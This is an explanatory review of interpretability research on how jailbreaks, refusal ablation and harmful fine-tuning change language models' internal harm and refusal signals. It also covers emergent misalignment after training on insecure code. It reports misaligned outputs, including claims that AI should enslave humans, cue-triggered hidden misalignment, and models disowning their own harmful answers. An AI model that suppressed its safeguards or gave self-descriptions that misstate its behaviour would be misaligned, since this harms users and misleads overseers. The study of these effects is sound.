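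Fine-tuning gave a similar result. After Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the internal harm signal "remained largely unchanged". According to their project page, the training had little effect on the refusal signal either. If so, the models may have learned to respond differently to both signals rather than losing either. Either way, the models' harm judgement changed little while their behaviour reversed, much as a person can start to act differently without changing their beliefs.

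Some jailbreaks suppress the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Chua and colleagues studied three types of successful jailbreak prompt, mainly in a Llama model and a Qwen model. One type suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal active. Another suppressed the harm signal, and a third suppressed both, so that the hidden states looked much like those for harmless prompts. "The model's attitude changed" could describe all three, but the model still represents the request as harmful only in the first.

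The prompts that suppressed only the harm signal left the refusal signal active, yet the model complied. This is hard to explain if the refusal signal at the end of the prompt determines what the model does. That signal may be one influence among several, or the direction may detect something that usually accompanies refusal but does not always produce it.

Chua and colleagues also measured the signals as the models wrote their answers, averaging hidden states over the first 32 tokens. The harm signal came back strongly for two of the three types and more weakly for the third. They conclude that a model can recognise harmful content as it writes it, even if it failed to recognise the request as harmful.

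However, one judgement is about the request and the other is about the answer. A model could class an innocent-sounding question about a neighbour's door as harmless, then class its own instructions for forcing the door as harmful, without having known what the user wanted. Chua and colleagues built their direction for answers by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it measures a property of the text being written and can't show how the model judged the request before it began answering.

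They then trained models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together. On four types of jailbreak, this cut the average success rate from 43% to 9% in the Llama model and from 63% to 13% in the Qwen model. Ordinary refusal training on the same examples cut it to 16% and 26%, but also made the models refuse many more harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous. Models trained to link the signals refused fewer of these prompts than they had before any extra training. This fits the idea that the original models could detect harm without acting on it. But the new method also included a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts, so the comparison with ordinary refusal training isn't quite fair.

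The effect of further training seems to vary as well. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared models that had lost their safeguards in different ways but complied with harmful requests about equally often. They asked each model whether such requests broke safety policy or sought harmful guidance, and whether an assistant should refuse them. Models given one kind of training answered much as the originals had, but after another kind, the models' stated judgements collapsed. This doesn't directly contradict Zhao and colleagues, who measured hidden states. A model might keep an internal signal of harm but learn to answer "no" when asked about it.

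Kabir and Tiganj also tested whether the surviving judgements could still affect behaviour. They told the models to reflect on safety before answering and scored the models' compliance from 1 to 5.

| Model | Stated harm judgements | Compliance before reflection | Compliance after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Intact | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen | Collapsed | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama | Intact | 5.0 | 2.7 |
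| Llama | Collapsed | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The Qwen results fit the idea that reflection brings a dormant judgement back into use. The Llama results don't, because reflection helped just as much when the stated judgements had collapsed. Llama may still have had a harm judgement that the questions didn't reveal, or the instruction to reflect may simply have cued it to refuse.

Findings about a few models may not generalise even to very similar ones. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that two small models from the same pre-training run failed on almost exactly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.81 when the models came from separate runs on the same data, with the same safety training. So a jailbreak that suppresses the refusal signal in one model might act differently, or not work at all,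 in another model trained the same way.

### Moral judgement as a further signal

A model that classifies burglary as harmful may also represent it as wrong, and refusal could depend on either. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer publishes versions from throughout its training. The test used 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the model's hidden states from one request in a pair to the other, and measured how far this shifted the model's moral judgement and its decision about whether to refuse.

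The copied parts lay along directions that represent moral content. Copying more of these directions should more strongly affect anything that depends on moral content in general. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect of copying everything.

| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgement | 5% | 46% | 59% | 66% |
| Effect on refusal | 3% | 27% | 22% | 24% |

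Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. Copying a single harmfulness direction had a 33% effect on refusal, at least as much as any number of moral directions. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on harm and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. The evidence for a gap between the two rows is suggestive at best, because there were only 42 pairs and a 95% interval for a closely related difference included zero (−0.07 to 0.39).

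Removing refusal gave similar results. OLMo's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while its moral judgements stayed about as accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removing refusal cut the accuracy of moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions hardly affected it. Copying moral directions in Llama also affected refusal about as much as it affected moral judgement. Refusal and moral judgement are apparently much more entangled in Llama than in OLMo, so an intervention that changes only one of them in one model may change both in another.

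### Whether the harm signal is about harm

All of this assumes that the harmfulness direction represents harmfulness rather than something that tends to accompany it in the examples, such as the style of the requests. Many harmful requests in research datasets are blunt commands to write a tutorial or give instructions, while the harmless examples may be ordinary questions.

In 2026 an independent researcher tested one version of this worry on nine models and published the results on an online forum. The researcher wrote 20 sets of four short texts. Each set contained a request and a statement about something harmful, such as a bomb, and a request and a statement about something harmless, such as a candle. The researcher could then compare how grammatical form and content affected a direction related to refusal.

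Grammatical form mattered far more. Its average partial eta squared was 0.638, compared with 0.083 for content. This statistic divides the variation due to one factor by the sum of that variation and whatever none of the factors explains:

η²ₚ = *SS*(factor) / [*SS*(factor) + *SS*(error)]

Here *SS* is a sum of squared differences. A value of 0.638 means that, with the effects of content set aside, about 64% of the variation came from whether the text was a request or a statement. The effect of content was small and mostly in the wrong direction, with harmless texts scoring higher than harmful ones in 77% of the comparisons.

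But the researcher didn't test Zhao's harmfulness direction, or even Arditi's refusal direction. The researcher derived the direction they did test from 15 pairs of stock phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", by averaging hidden states over every token in a text. These phrases differ in style as well as meaning, so it isn't surprising that the result tracked style. Averaging also gives grammar more weight than content, because turning a request into a statement changes most of the words, while replacing a bomb with a candle changes one or two.

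The researcher then built a second direction from pairs of requests that differed only in content, which is closer to what Zhao and colleagues did. Form still dominated, at 0.613 to 0.006. The method, principal component analysis, may again explain the result. It finds the line along which a set of differences varies most, normally after subtracting the average difference. If the researcher included that step, it removed whatever all the harmful texts had in common, which subtracting one group's average from another's is meant to keep.

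The forum study therefore doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues, but it shows that their grouping result needs a control for style. The two groups of harmful instructions, accepted and refused, might be close together at the end of the instruction only because they were written in a similar style.

Experiments with probes for harmful requests support this concern. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden state of a prompt's last token that were more than 98% accurate on prompts like those in their training data. They then made the harmful prompts harmless but kept their grammar, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%, so the probes classed most of these harmless prompts as malicious. When they also rephrased the prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

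Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction raises a similar worry. It comes from the last token of the instruction, so it could partly reflect which token that is. If, say, most of the harmless examples ended with a full stop and most of the harmful ones didn't, subtracting the averages would give a direction that partly separates full stops from other tokens.

These problems cast more doubt on the grouping of hidden states than on the reply inversion test. Differences in punctuation and grammar can let a probe separate two groups of prompts, but it is hard to see why adding a direction for full stops would make a model answer that a cake could cause harm. The harmfulness direction may well combine harm and style, with the harm component changing the model's answers and the style component helping the probe separate the prompts. Someone who used the direction only to check whether a jailbroken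 model still represented a request as harmful could then mistake a change in wording for a change in judgement.

### Harm judgement as a belief

Even if the direction represents harm, it would be a mistake to call it the model's attitude, because "this is dangerous" is a belief about an object. Zhao and colleagues asked their models whether a request could cause harm. That is a question of fact, and the right answer for a request about a cake or a bomb doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

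*TrojanPraise* gives each prompt an "attitude" score and interprets a high score as a sign that the model identifies the prompt as harmful. In its tests, every failed jailbreak attempt had a high score. The model refuses the request in a failed attempt, so the score could reflect the harm judgement, the refusal signal or both. In each case, it doesn't measure how favourably the model evaluates anything.

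In Fishbein and Ajzen's formula, *b* is the strength of a belief and *e* is how good or bad the person considers the attribute. A probe for harm measures something like *b*, not *e*. Someone might be 90% sure that teaching a stranger to pick locks will lead to a burglary. If they stopped minding burglary, their attitude to the teaching would improve, but *b* would still be 0.9. Similarly, a jailbreak that changed only *e* would not change the probe's reading.

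A probe trained on dangerous and safe scenes has the same limitation. The scenes usually differ in how good they are as well as how dangerous, so the researcher can't tell which property the probe has learned. Separating them takes examples of all four combinations:

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Carrying a child out of a burning house | Setting fire to the house |
| Safe | Returning a lost wallet | Keeping the wallet |

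A probe for danger should group the rescuer with the arsonist, whereas a probe for favour should group the rescuer with the person who returns the wallet. A probe trained only on arson and returned wallets could learn either distinction and score perfectly.

Calling something harmful is less purely descriptive than stating its weight or colour, because it means that someone is left worse off, which seems to involve a judgement about what is good for them. But a person can make that judgement without disfavouring the harm. A burglar can agree that burglary harms its victims and still be in favour of it, even though people usually disfavour what they judge to be bad for someone.

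Evaluations and harm judgements may change together often enough to cause problems in practice. When researchers made people like an invented group more, those people also came to see the group as more moral. If models behave similarly, a real change in evaluation could also change the harm judgement, and a probe for harm would detect that change without measuring the evaluation itself.

Refusal is no better as a measure of attitude. A shop assistant who refuses to sell wine to a sixteen-year-old may love wine and think the law is silly. The refusal shows that the assistant follows a rule. People often act in ways that don't match their attitudes, and a model trained to decline certain requests might do so without having any attitude towards their subject.

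Moral judgement comes closer, because it at least distinguishes approval from disapproval. But a model's answer that burglary is wrong may reflect what people generally think. Just as people can know a stereotype without believing it, a model could accurately represent that most people condemn burglary without having anything inside it that counts as disfavouring burglary.

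## What else changes when a model stops refusing

A change of attitude should also affect a model's answers to questions it would never have refused, whereas a loss of refusal alone should not. Two groups of researchers have run tests of this general kind, but neither asked models about the activities they refuse to help with.

### Opinions about minds

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, suppressed refusal in three small open models and compared the models' answers to a set of questions before and after. Most of the questions came from a questionnaire that measures how readily people attribute minds to things, with items such as whether a cheetah experiences emotions or whether the ocean has consciousness. Others were about whether the model itself was conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether it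 had a soul. Each model answered each question 100 times before and 100 times after. The answers were on an 11-point scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"), except for a question about belief in God, which had four possible answers that the researchers converted to the same scale.

The table gives the rise in the average rating. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, except in the last row.

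| Subject of the question | All three models | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 2.28 | 1.82 | 3.41 | 1.61 |
| Animals | 1.62 | 0.88 | 2.92 | 1.07 |
| The model itself | 2.07 | 1.26 | 3.16 | 1.75 |
| God | 2.94 | 2.81 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| God, without written reasoning | 0.43 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Ratings also rose by more than two points for technology and for natural things such as mountains and the wind. Ratings of human minds rose by only 0.74 points, just short of statistical significance. The original models attributed less mind to non-human things than a sample of 500 Americans did, but with refusal suppressed, they attributed more than the Americans to everything except animals.

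The result for God is the least reliable. It rests on a single question, and one of the three models didn't change at all. Most of the effect also disappeared when the models answered without writing out their reasoning, including all of the six-point rise in Gemma-2-2B.

The models' abilities changed much less. On 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, average accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points. The rise was not statistically significant, and the result makes a fall of more than about one point unlikely. Three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or want, showed no significant change either. One test describes a shopper who picks up a can of soup that contains broken glass, and the model has to predict what she will do next. Theory of mind may still have worsened, because accuracy on one of the three tests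 dropped by 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about one.

Kim and colleagues also looked for a connection between refusal and mind-attribution in Llama's hidden states. They took a safety direction from the difference between refusals and compliant replies, and a mind-attribution direction from the difference between replies that affirm that something has a mind and replies that deny it. In the base model, which has had only pre-training, the two directions were 97 degrees apart, close to a right angle. In the instruction-tuned version, which Meta had trained to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests, they were 122 degrees apart. Moving a hidden state ten units towards refusal would therefore move it about one unit away from mind-attribution in the base model and about five units in the tuned one.

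The angle between the safety direction and a direction for theory of mind changed less, from 85 to 77 degrees. A direction for replies about physical properties, such as whether a robot is durable, didn't move significantly relative to the safety direction, so talk about robots in general doesn't explain the shift. But the angles come from the model's last layer, where the change was unusually large. The cosine fell by 0.41 there, compared with an average of 0.17 across all 32 layers.

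The angles suggest that the new opinions may be a side effect of suppressing refusal. Instruction tuning may have taught Llama to deny that things have minds in much the same way as it refuses requests, so suppressing refusal would also weaken the denials. Mind-attribution could then rise without any change in attitude. This explanation is tentative, because the angles compare Llama before and after instruction tuning, not before and after the researchers suppressed refusal, and they come from only one of the three models.

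Kim and colleagues think developers didn't intend this side effect. As evidence, they point out that only six of the 260 harmful requests in their study presupposed to any degree that an AI has human qualities. But they chose those requests themselves, and Meta's and Google's own training data may well have included examples that directly trained the models to deny consciousness.

### Beliefs among the changed opinions

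Most of the opinions that changed are beliefs, so these results only superficially resemble the human pattern in which evaluation changes while knowledge stays the same. For example, "Chatbots have minds of their own" is a claim about what chatbots are like. None of the questions were about how good or bad anything was.

Some of the new answers are probably wrong, too. The technology questions included whether a television experiences emotions and whether a car has free will, and few people would consider higher ratings on these more accurate. If the models would rely on these answers in other tasks, their factual knowledge of televisions and cars got worse in a way that MMLU doesn't test.

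The models in this study therefore kept their abilities but changed their stated opinions, which is not the same as keeping their beliefs but changing their attitudes. They could still pass an exam and predict what a shopper would do, but they gave different answers about what has a mind.

The changes are also too broad to be a new attitude to any one thing, since ratings rose for chatbots, mountains and cheetahs. The models may just have become more likely to agree or to choose high numbers, which would look like attributing more mind because a higher rating always meant more mind. The smaller rise for humans is slight evidence against this, but those ratings may have started near the top of the scale. Ratings of physical properties would have helped to test this explanation, but Kim and colleagues used such properties only to compare directions.

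The models may instead have become more likely to answer as a person would. If a developer has trained a model to say that it has no religious beliefs, the model will probably choose "I don't believe in God now, and I never have". Once it stops describing itself as an AI, it may answer as an American survey respondent would.

It is also unclear whether suppressing refusal releases opinions that a model already had or disturbs its judgement in general. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, investigated this with a task that gives a model nothing to refuse. Two models, Gemma and Qwen, predicted whether shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall, each in its original form and with refusal suppressed. The originals made 10,800 predictions without refusing once. With refusal suppressed, Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often and Qwen 7.4 points more often.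 Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

Developers are unlikely to have trained these models to hide optimism about Polish shares, so disturbance is the better explanation. It may also be the better explanation for some of the changes that Kim and colleagues found. A jailbroken model's new opinion may not be one that refusal had been hiding, and it may be unrelated to why the model now complies.

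### Compliance and stated values

A double dissociation would be better evidence that refusal and stated values are separate. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, compared two kinds of training that might provide one. They fine-tuned some models to comply with harmful requests, and others on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about.

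They then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated how well each answer agreed with human values, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned, and the researchers left out answers too incoherent to judge.

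After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model, after the same training. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and praise for Nazi ideology. Researchers call such broad change after narrow training "emergent misalignment."

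| Further training | Explicit harmful requests | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Typically still refuses | 20% of answers misaligned (GPT-4o) |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Complies | No comparable broad misalignment |

These results have the form of a double dissociation, so they can't be explained only by refusals being more fragile than values. If they could, training that changed a model's stated values should have destroyed its refusals first. Refusals are fragile, however. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 84 of 138 models complied with harmful requests at least ten percentage points more often after fine-tuning on harmless data.

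Betley and colleagues don't give the rates at which either group accepted harmful requests, so it is hard to say how complete the separation is. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case, a version of GPT-4o that isn't strictly jailbroken, because OpenAI had never trained it to refuse. They found that 7% of its answers to 44 questions were misaligned. These answers came from a few narrow areas, such as dangerous advice to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general misalignment.

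When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned this model on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as an ordinary GPT-4o given the same training. A model's stated values can therefore change a great deal even if it has no refusals to remove, which is further evidence that refusals and stated values are separable.

The models trained to comply are the most important evidence on whether jailbreaks change attitudes. They stopped refusing but didn't become generally hostile or malicious, so a model can lose its refusals without adopting generally bad values. Its attitudes could still have changed more narrowly. Someone who comes to approve of lock-picking doesn't usually start wanting to enslave humanity, and asking about ruling the world probably wouldn't reveal the new opinion. To detect it, researchers would have to ask these models how they rate lock-picking, forgery or whatever else they now help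 with, and compare the ratings with those of the original model.

### Where the dissociation breaks down

The insecure-code effect is much less common than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models by training them on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model was trained twice on each kind of code, with different random seeds. Only two of the 12 were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed the effect in only one run.

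Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that Betley and colleagues selected the eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions that Betley's group registered in advance, 6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 20% on the selected eight.

Even in the models that showed the effect, it came late in training. On average, they had acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before their answers to other questions became significantly worse. Learning to do something harmful evidently doesn't automatically change a model's stated values. Most of the open models show only half of the double dissociation, because training on insecure code changed neither their refusals nor, as far as these tests could detect, their values.

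Sometimes, though, the tests may have asked the wrong questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They expressed each change as a share of the largest increase possible:

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ is the rate afterwards, so a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18. So it could be premature to conclude that compliant models keep their old values. Kim and colleagues' models might also have given unremarkable answers about ruling the world, even though their opinions about chatbots had changed.

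Domingues and colleagues also found that a model's answers can become much more dangerous even when it refuses nearly as often as before. In Ministral-3-14B, the model that changed most, the refusal rate fell by only about six percentage points on average, but dangerous content rose by 0.64 of the possible increase. These averages cover all 13 datasets, not just insecure code, and the model also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so incompetence may account for some of the change. Still, a steady refusal rate is weak evidence that a model's compliance with harmful requests hasn't changed.

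A change in stated values can also stay hidden until a prompt contains the right cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code format.

They also revisited a control condition from the original research, in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Models trained on these examples had shown no broad misalignment in the earlier tests, so Betley and colleagues had inferred that the assistant's apparent intentions in the training examples mattered more than the code itself. But after the same training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the questions included cues from the training prompts.

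Models trained to comply with harmful requests might contain a similar hidden change that appears only in conversations resembling their training. If so, the double dissociation would be weaker than it looks, because the evidence that these models kept their values comes from questions that don't resemble that training. Such a change would also be odd as an attitude. People's evaluations vary with the situation, but their view of slavery, for example, doesn't normally depend on the format of the answer, such as whether it has to be written in Python.

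### How a model describes itself

Answers to open-ended questions are also an uncertain guide to a model's values, because a model's description of itself may contradict its other answers. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. They then showed each copy descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned with human values and one not, and asked which it resembled more.

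The copies trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. The copies trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet when the researchers gave each copy ten attempts at each of 350 other questions, the insecure-code copy produced a harmful answer to 65% of them, and the legal and security copies did so for more than 90%.

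The insecure-code copy also tended to disown its harmful answers. Weckauff and colleagues showed it one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. It chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. Earlier work suggested a closer match between behaviour and self-description. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rated themselves worse as their behaviour worsened, and that their ratings recovered after retraining. Whether a model's self-description matches its behaviour seems to depend partly on the training data.

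In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a related separation between producing harmful answers and being able to recognise and explain their harm.

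## Whether evaluation can move without moving meaning

The psychological account assumes that a person can come to like lock-picking more or less while their other associations with it stay the same. This may be harder in a language model, because the same list of numbers represents how good lock-picking is, how dangerous it is and what it involves.

### Overlapping directions

Suppose a model has one direction for good–bad and another for safe–dangerous, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, which makes them 60 degrees apart. A researcher steers the word "lock-picking" 0.33 units towards good. The word also moves towards safe by

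0.33 × 0.5 = 0.165

Nobody has given the model any information about the risks of lock-picking, but it now represents lock-picking as safer.

The researcher can prevent this spillover by stepping only in the part of the good–bad direction that is at right angles to safe–dangerous. If *g* and *s* are the two directions, each of length 1, that part is *g* − 0.5*s*. It lies 30 degrees from *g*, so a full step of 0.33 along it moves the word 0.33 × 0.866 = 0.286 units towards good and leaves its position on safe–dangerous unchanged. (If the researcher deletes the overlap but doesn't lengthen the step back to 0.33, the word moves only 0.2475 units towards good.)

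The cost of avoiding spillover depends on the cosine:

| Cosine between the directions | Spillover from an ordinary step of 0.33 | Movement towards good from a step of 0.33 with no spillover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.328 |
| 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.315 |
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.286 |
| 0.9 | 0.297 | 0.144 |

Evaluation is inseparable from safety only if the cosine between their directions is 1 or −1. At any value in between, evaluation can change somewhat without a change in safety. But this takes a carefully chosen step, and a jailbreak isn't guaranteed to change the model in that way.

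The corrected direction may also no longer represent goodness as people understand it. If being safe is part of what makes many things good, then goodness apart from safety is a different property. A researcher who avoids spillover this way could therefore end up changing something other than the evaluation they set out to change.

### Connotations that move together

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, by Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), measures such overlaps in the list of numbers that a model assigns to each word before its first layer. They analysed 301 words and 28 scales from a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. To find the direction for a scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad", subtracted one word's numbers from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences.

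In one of Google's Gemma models, many pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.05, but many others had one between 0.1 and 0.3. The more similarly people rated words on two scales, the closer the model's directions for those scales tended to be, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two measures. If the directions overlapped only by chance because the space had too few dimensions, the overlaps wouldn't match people's ratings this way.

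Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between dimensions and that other researchers had used to reduce spillover. Afterwards, the words' positions matched people's ratings about 20% less well. This supports the worry that removing a direction's overlaps makes it a worse measure of what people mean by "good". The evidence is indirect, though, because whitening changes the whole space, while the step in the lock-picking example removes a single overlap.

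The list of numbers a model first assigns to a word is the same in every sentence, so these results might not hold once the model has started to interpret a text. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, therefore examined hidden states in the middle layers of two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion weights. They used 360 words and 32 scales from the same survey. The words' positions along the models' directions correlated with people's ratings on every scale, with coefficients from about 0.3 to just over 0.8.

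The 32 directions also shared much of their variation. If they had all been at right angles, any three dimensions would have accounted for about 9% of it, but the first three accounted for more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one. The first closely matched the good–bad dimension Osgood had found in people, while the second and third matched the other human dimensions less well.

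Kozlowski and Boutyline then tested whether the overlaps affect a model's answers. They steered a word along one direction and asked the model to choose between two opposites from a different scale. For example, they might steer "piano" towards beautiful and ask whether the model associated it more with soft or hard. The step was 0.33 times the length of the hidden state. They changed only the word's own tokens, so the steering couldn't directly push the model towards a particular answer. The shift on the second scale was roughly proportional to the cosine between the two directions, as expected from the geometry.

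Steering's effects on other ratings were about ten times smaller in the 70-billion-weight model. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model resists steering in general, because steering also had a much weaker effect on the scale it was meant to change. They don't think the result shows that larger models keep these properties further apart. The ratio between the two effects measures how entangled the properties are. If steering moves the intended rating by 20 percentage points and another rating by 6 in a small model, and by 2 and 0.6 points in a large one, the two properties are equally entangled in both.

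These experiments show that evaluation is hard to change without changing a word's connotations, but they provide much less evidence about facts. Whether a piano is soft or hard is a matter of association, and neither study reports asking the steered models how many keys a piano has. Kozlowski and colleagues report choosing a step size that, in preliminary tests, kept the models' output coherent and preserved the words' definitions. If that is right, a model can come to associate "winter" more with kindness while still knowing that it is the season after autumn. This is close to the pattern that researchers attribute to jailbroken models, except that a whole group of associations changes with the evaluation.

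### Good deeds and good grammar

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that many language models confuse how moral an act is with how grammatical the sentence describing it is, though people can easily tell the two apart. They took 17 sentences about acts that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. They wrote another set of sentences that mentioned an object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, and varied the object's price.

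People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated across the first set (0.05), as were moral ratings and shop prices across the second (also 0.05). The table shows how strongly each model's ratings of grammar and economic value followed people's ratings of morality.

| | Grammar and morality | Economic value and morality |
|---|---|---|
| People's grammar ratings; shop prices | 0.05 | 0.05 |
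| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of sentences on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

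The results for economic value are harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues compared the models' ratings with shop prices rather than people's estimates, so people might make the same mistake. The models also rated whole sentences, so a rating might reasonably have reflected the greater value of donating a kidney, not just the value of the watch in the background. The grammar ratings don't have either problem, but the closed models and some of the open ones rated grammar almost as people did. Storing moral value and grammatical correctness in the same numbers evidently doesn't have to make a model confuse them.

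The influence also went mostly one way, as the models' moral ratings hardly depended on grammar or price. Overlapping directions can't explain this by themselves, because the cosine between two directions is the same in either order. But the sentences may vary much more along one direction than the other. If they span 10 units of morality and 1 unit of grammar, and the cosine is 0.3, morality can shift the grammar reading by up to 3 units, while grammar can shift the moral reading by at most 0.3. Cho and colleagues suggest that training may emphasize moral judgement more, which could produce such a difference.

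To test whether moral information was causing the mistakes, they intervened on the direction for morality. Simply removing it didn't work reliably, so they reversed it:

*h*′ = *h* − 2(*h*·*v*)*v*

Here *v* is the moral direction, with length 1. A hidden state with a moral reading of 3 ends up with −3 and stays the same in every direction perpendicular to *v*. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68 at its lowest. The correlation between its ratings of economic value and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings also became more accurate.

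The improvement is good evidence that moral information had been interfering with the other judgements. But it is odd that reversing the information helped, since a fully reversed moral signal should have made the model rate immoral sentences as more grammatical. The model may store moral value in several places, so reversing one copy cancels out others. If so, no single direction contains all of its moral evaluation.

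Cho and colleagues also checked judgements about the sizes of animals, the temperatures of American states and how wet different kinds of weather are. None of these changed when they intervened on the directions for morality, grammar or economic value. This counts in favour of separating evaluation from knowledge, because a researcher can alter a model's moral judgements substantially without disturbing everything else it represents. But size, temperature and wetness have little to do with morality. A stricter test would check beliefs about the same acts that the moral ratings concerned, such as whether abandoning a child is dangerous or how often it happens.

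The entanglement appeared in models with only pre-training as well as in finished chat models, so refusal training probably didn't create it. The overlaps may come from human language, in which "good" describes deeds, sentences and watches.

### One mechanism for several kinds of judgement

Evaluations could also be entangled because a model uses the same parts to produce them. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) investigates this in 14 open models with up to 14 billion weights. The study uses pairs of short phrases that differ by a few tokens. Some pairs differ morally, such as one phrase about comforting a crying child and one about mocking the child. Others differ in prudence, manners, beauty or the quality of someone's reasoning. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose checked what each pair was about, and 227 pairs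 passed.

The attention part of each layer is made up of separate units called attention heads. The researchers copied a head's output from one phrase in a pair to the other and measured how far the model's judgement shifted. In each model, they had already found ten heads that strongly affected moral judgements. If those heads were specific to morality, they should have accounted for less of the effect on judgements about manners or prudence.

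The heads accounted for about as much of the effect on moral pairs as on other pairs. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on other pairs was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. Removing the heads' output reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter on both kinds of pair.

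The models still represented which kind of judgement a phrase called for. When Liga and colleagues asked them what each phrase was a matter of, such as morality or manners, the models gave the highest probability to the standard people had chosen 81% to 92% of the time. Removing a direction for this information weakened moral preferences by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. A model can therefore represent theft as a moral matter and rudeness as a matter of manners, yet use largely the same parts to evaluate both.

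The same heads also mattered when nobody had done anything right or wrong. Liga and colleagues tested 58 pairs in which something good or bad happened to a person. The heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on judgements of conduct when the prompt didn't contain "morally", and a somewhat smaller share when it did.

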